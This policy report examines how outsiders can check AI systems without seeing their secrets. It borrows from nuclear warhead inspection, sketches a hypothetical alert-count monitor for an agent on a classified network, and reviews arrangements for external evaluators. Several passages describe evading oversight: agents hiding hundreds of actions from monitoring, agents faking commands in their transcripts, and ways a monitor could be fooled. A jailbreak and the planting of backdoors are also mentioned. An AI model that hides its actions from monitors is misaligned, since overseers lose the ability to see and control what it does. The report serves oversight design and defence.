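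The UK–Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, studied whether a country without nuclear weapons could take part in such an inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars Norwegian inspectors from learning how a British weapon works. In a 2009 exercise, the two countries swapped roles. Norway played a nuclear-armed state with a mock weapon containing radioactive cobalt, and British inspectors checked it with a barrier the two countries had developed together.

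The exercise showed that a barrier can be simple enough for both countries to understand, but not that a nuclear power would let foreign inspectors use one on a real warhead. The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002 without the IAEA inspecting any weapons material under it.

### Why must both sides trust the box?

The host fears that the barrier might secretly store the measurements or transmit them by radio, so the host wants to control the equipment and keep it afterwards.

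The inspectors fear that the host has rigged the light. They would like to take the barrier apart after the measurement, but by then its memory may contain secrets, so their trust has to come mainly from what they do before the measurement.

One method is to build several identical copies. Suppose there are ten, and the host has secretly rigged one. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take the other nine apart. If their examination can find any tampering, the host has only a one-in-ten chance of getting the rigged copy into use undetected. The inspectors can also test the barrier on an ordinary radioactive source. Everyone knows that source's properties, so the barrier can safely display the full measurement.

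Both sides also have to fix the thresholds in advance, because repeated yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret. If a rival knows that a weapon contains between 0 and 8 kilograms of plutonium, the rival can first ask whether it contains more than 4. Each answer halves the range, so after three questions the range is only 1 kilogram wide.

### A red or green light for an AI log

The same idea could let outsiders oversee an AI system without reading its secret logs. There is no public example of this, so the details here are hypothetical.

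Suppose an agency runs an AI agent on a classified network. A monitor reads the agent's actions and counts severe alerts. The agency and an outside safety board have agreed on what "severe" means and on a limit of five alerts a week. Every Friday the board learns only whether the count exceeded five.

The result can be more informative than it looks. If alerts arrive independently at an average rate of λ a week, the chance of a red light is:

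P(red) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24 + λ⁵/120)

If false alarms average two a week, the light turns red in about 1.7 per cent of weeks, or roughly once every 14 months. If a fault doubles the average to four, the light turns red in about 21 per cent of weeks, so the board would wait about five weeks, on average, for the first red light.

But the alerts would also double if twice as many analysts used the agent, so the board couldn't tell whether the model was failing or more people were using it. The monitor could count alerts per thousand tasks instead, but the board still wouldn't know what had caused the alerts.

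The board would also show the same light for six alerts as for 600, and it would miss a single serious incident. If the agent tried to copy secret files to an outside computer, the monitor might raise just one severe alert, and the light would stay green. A better design would add a second light for any alert of the most serious kind.

Even one light can reveal something. If it turned red during a military crisis, a rival might guess that the agency was using the agent heavily or had lost control of it. The agency could reduce this risk by delaying its reports, though the board would then hear of problems later.

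Either the agency or the agent could fool the monitor. Officials could lower the severity of alerts, or move risky work to a system the monitor doesn't cover. The agent could hide its actions, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they made their transcripts show false commands. The board should treat a missing report as red, so that nobody benefits from turning the monitor off. An inspector could also plant a few harmful-looking test cases and check that the count rises, as warhead inspectors would with a known radioactive source. On a classified network, the inspector would need a security clearance.

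### Outsiders who can read the secrets

The American government has long used cleared outsiders to check secret work. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, has advised it since 1960. In 2006, JASON reviewed the weapons laboratories' estimates of how long the plutonium cores of American warheads would last. Its secret report concluded that most types of core would last at least 100 years. JASON published a summary, which members of Congress could use when deciding whether the country needed new warheads.

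Cleared experts still depend on the agencies that hire them. In 2019 the Pentagon ended its contract with JASON, and the group kept working because the NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, hired it.

AI developers face a similar problem with commercial secrets. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish three levels of access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for the think tank RUSI that drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. At the lowest level, an evaluator can only question the model and read its answers. At the middle level, she gets some internal information and may be able to adjust the model. At the highest, she can see everything, including the weights and training data.

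Giving testers more access to a model improves their tests but also increases what could be stolen. The study rates the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, because someone could use it to plant a backdoor or remove safeguards. Even asking the model questions can help someone find jailbreaks or train a copy of it. Shared weights can also leak, as happened in 2023 when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full model appeared on a public file-sharing network.

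The controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend would together make a good secure testing room. The developer screens the evaluators, gives them only the access their test needs, and logs their sessions. The evaluators work on systems that don't let them take data away, and their logins expire automatically.

These are mostly established security measures, but the study does not test them on an AI evaluation. Its risk ratings are expert judgements, and it leaves out government evaluators. Google supported the project. A secure room does not replace an export licence for a foreign evaluator, and a company's background check is not a security clearance.

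### What happened to the promise of embedded evaluators?

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise, but Anthropic has come closer to keeping it.

The table compares three arrangements. The first began before the promise, and The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes its terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the second, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, from the AI newsletter thezvi, describes the third. Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models secretly work against their developers.

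| Arrangement | Evaluators | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | One each from METR and Redwood Research, for three weeks | Code, documents and some staff, under escort and on OpenAI's devices | A broad summary; the evaluators could not independently disclose redactions |
| Anthropic, October | Six METR staff | Similar to the company's own risk assessors, but without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto over findings; METR can publicly question redactions |
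| OpenAI, November | Six Apollo staff, for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports; Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

OpenAI also signed agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. thezvi argues that these fall well short of Altman's promise. The projects are brief, the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and none has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. OpenAI presented the agreements as a first phase, so later ones may be broader.

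Apollo's terms with OpenAI include a useful rule for private conversations. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. An agency could apply the same rule to cleared evaluators, though it might object that a refusal itself reveals information.

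The July pilot shows that researchers with close access can find problems a company has missed. The pilot's two researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published. Good early access is less useful if nobody checks the fixes afterwards.

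UK AISI, a government tester, had the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's voluntary agreements with both bodies. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI found a jailbreak that worked across GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of expert testing. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but UK AISI could not properly test the final version.

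### When is a public summary good enough?

A summary is useful if readers can trust that it leaves out nothing that would change their minds. METR has tried to give them that assurance. In March 2026, it reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and addressed the company's redactions in its own public review (METR, 2026). In May, it said publicly that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its own conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low (METR, 2026), so evaluators can evidently criticise a company even when they depend on it for access.

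Four developers gave METR access to internal models and other private information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This is a good model for a releasable summary of a secret test, because it gives readers an independent judgement of what they can't see.

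The statement helps only if the missing material is unimportant. In autumn 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that mattered most to the conclusions about risk. Readers knew that findings were missing but still couldn't check the reasoning. The same would often happen with a classified AI test, because the most worrying result may also be the most secret.

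Another weakness is that companies may pay their own evaluators. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. The two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Non-profits can avoid some of this financial pressure by raising their own money. METR reported commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026, but few evaluators can raise that much.

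Evaluators can also be a security risk. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A less careful evaluator with access to several developers' secrets could expose them all at once.

Employees also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, an employee who has followed the dispute may hesitate to tell an evaluator about a problem. Written rules on what staff may share would help both sides.

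Evaluators of a classified AI system would need clearances and the agency's permission to publish a summary. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal for cleared research centres to check the NSA's benchmark would meet these requirements, but it is untested. Getting a clearance can take months, so the government would have to choose the evaluators before a model arrived. It would also have to find people who understand modern AI and are eligible for a clearance, and the eligibility rules would exclude many foreign experts.

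### Choosing a remedy

The earlier rule changes narrowed the controls themselves. For example, the State Department released the QRS-11 sensor for use in standby flight instruments. The table compares that approach with the other three. The judgements about cost and AI use are inferences from the cases.

| Remedy | Cost | Speed | Main risk of abuse | Best use in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing permission | Low once the rule exists | Immediate to 45 days in the nuclear rules | A company calls other work "safety" | Testing and filter repair with vetted foreign staff; mostly untested |
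| Information barrier | High to design, low to run | Years to agree, then quick results | The host rigs the result | Logs on classified networks; untested |
| Trusted evaluators | High, because experts must do the work | Weeks to months per study, plus any clearance | Theft, or pressure from whoever pays | Full logs and unreleased models; in early use |
| Narrower control | Low for users | Years in the sensor and cyber cases | Someone diverts the newly freed item | Standard testing software and finished filters; partly tested |

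Narrowing the control is the best remedy when officials can clearly describe what is harmless. They could do this for a sensor sealed inside an airliner's instrument, but it is harder for a test transcript that nobody has read yet. A permission that depends on who reads the transcript would work better in that case. Trusted evaluators are the only remedy of the four that can explain why a system failed, so an agency that installed a red and green light would still need them to investigate when the light turned red.

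Exempting foreign safety staff is probably the easiest place to start. The Commerce Department already exempted such people as a group in its letter of 26 June 2026 about Mythos 5. It could turn that exemption into a standing rule, with vetting and reporting duties like those at nuclear plants, before it next restricts a model.
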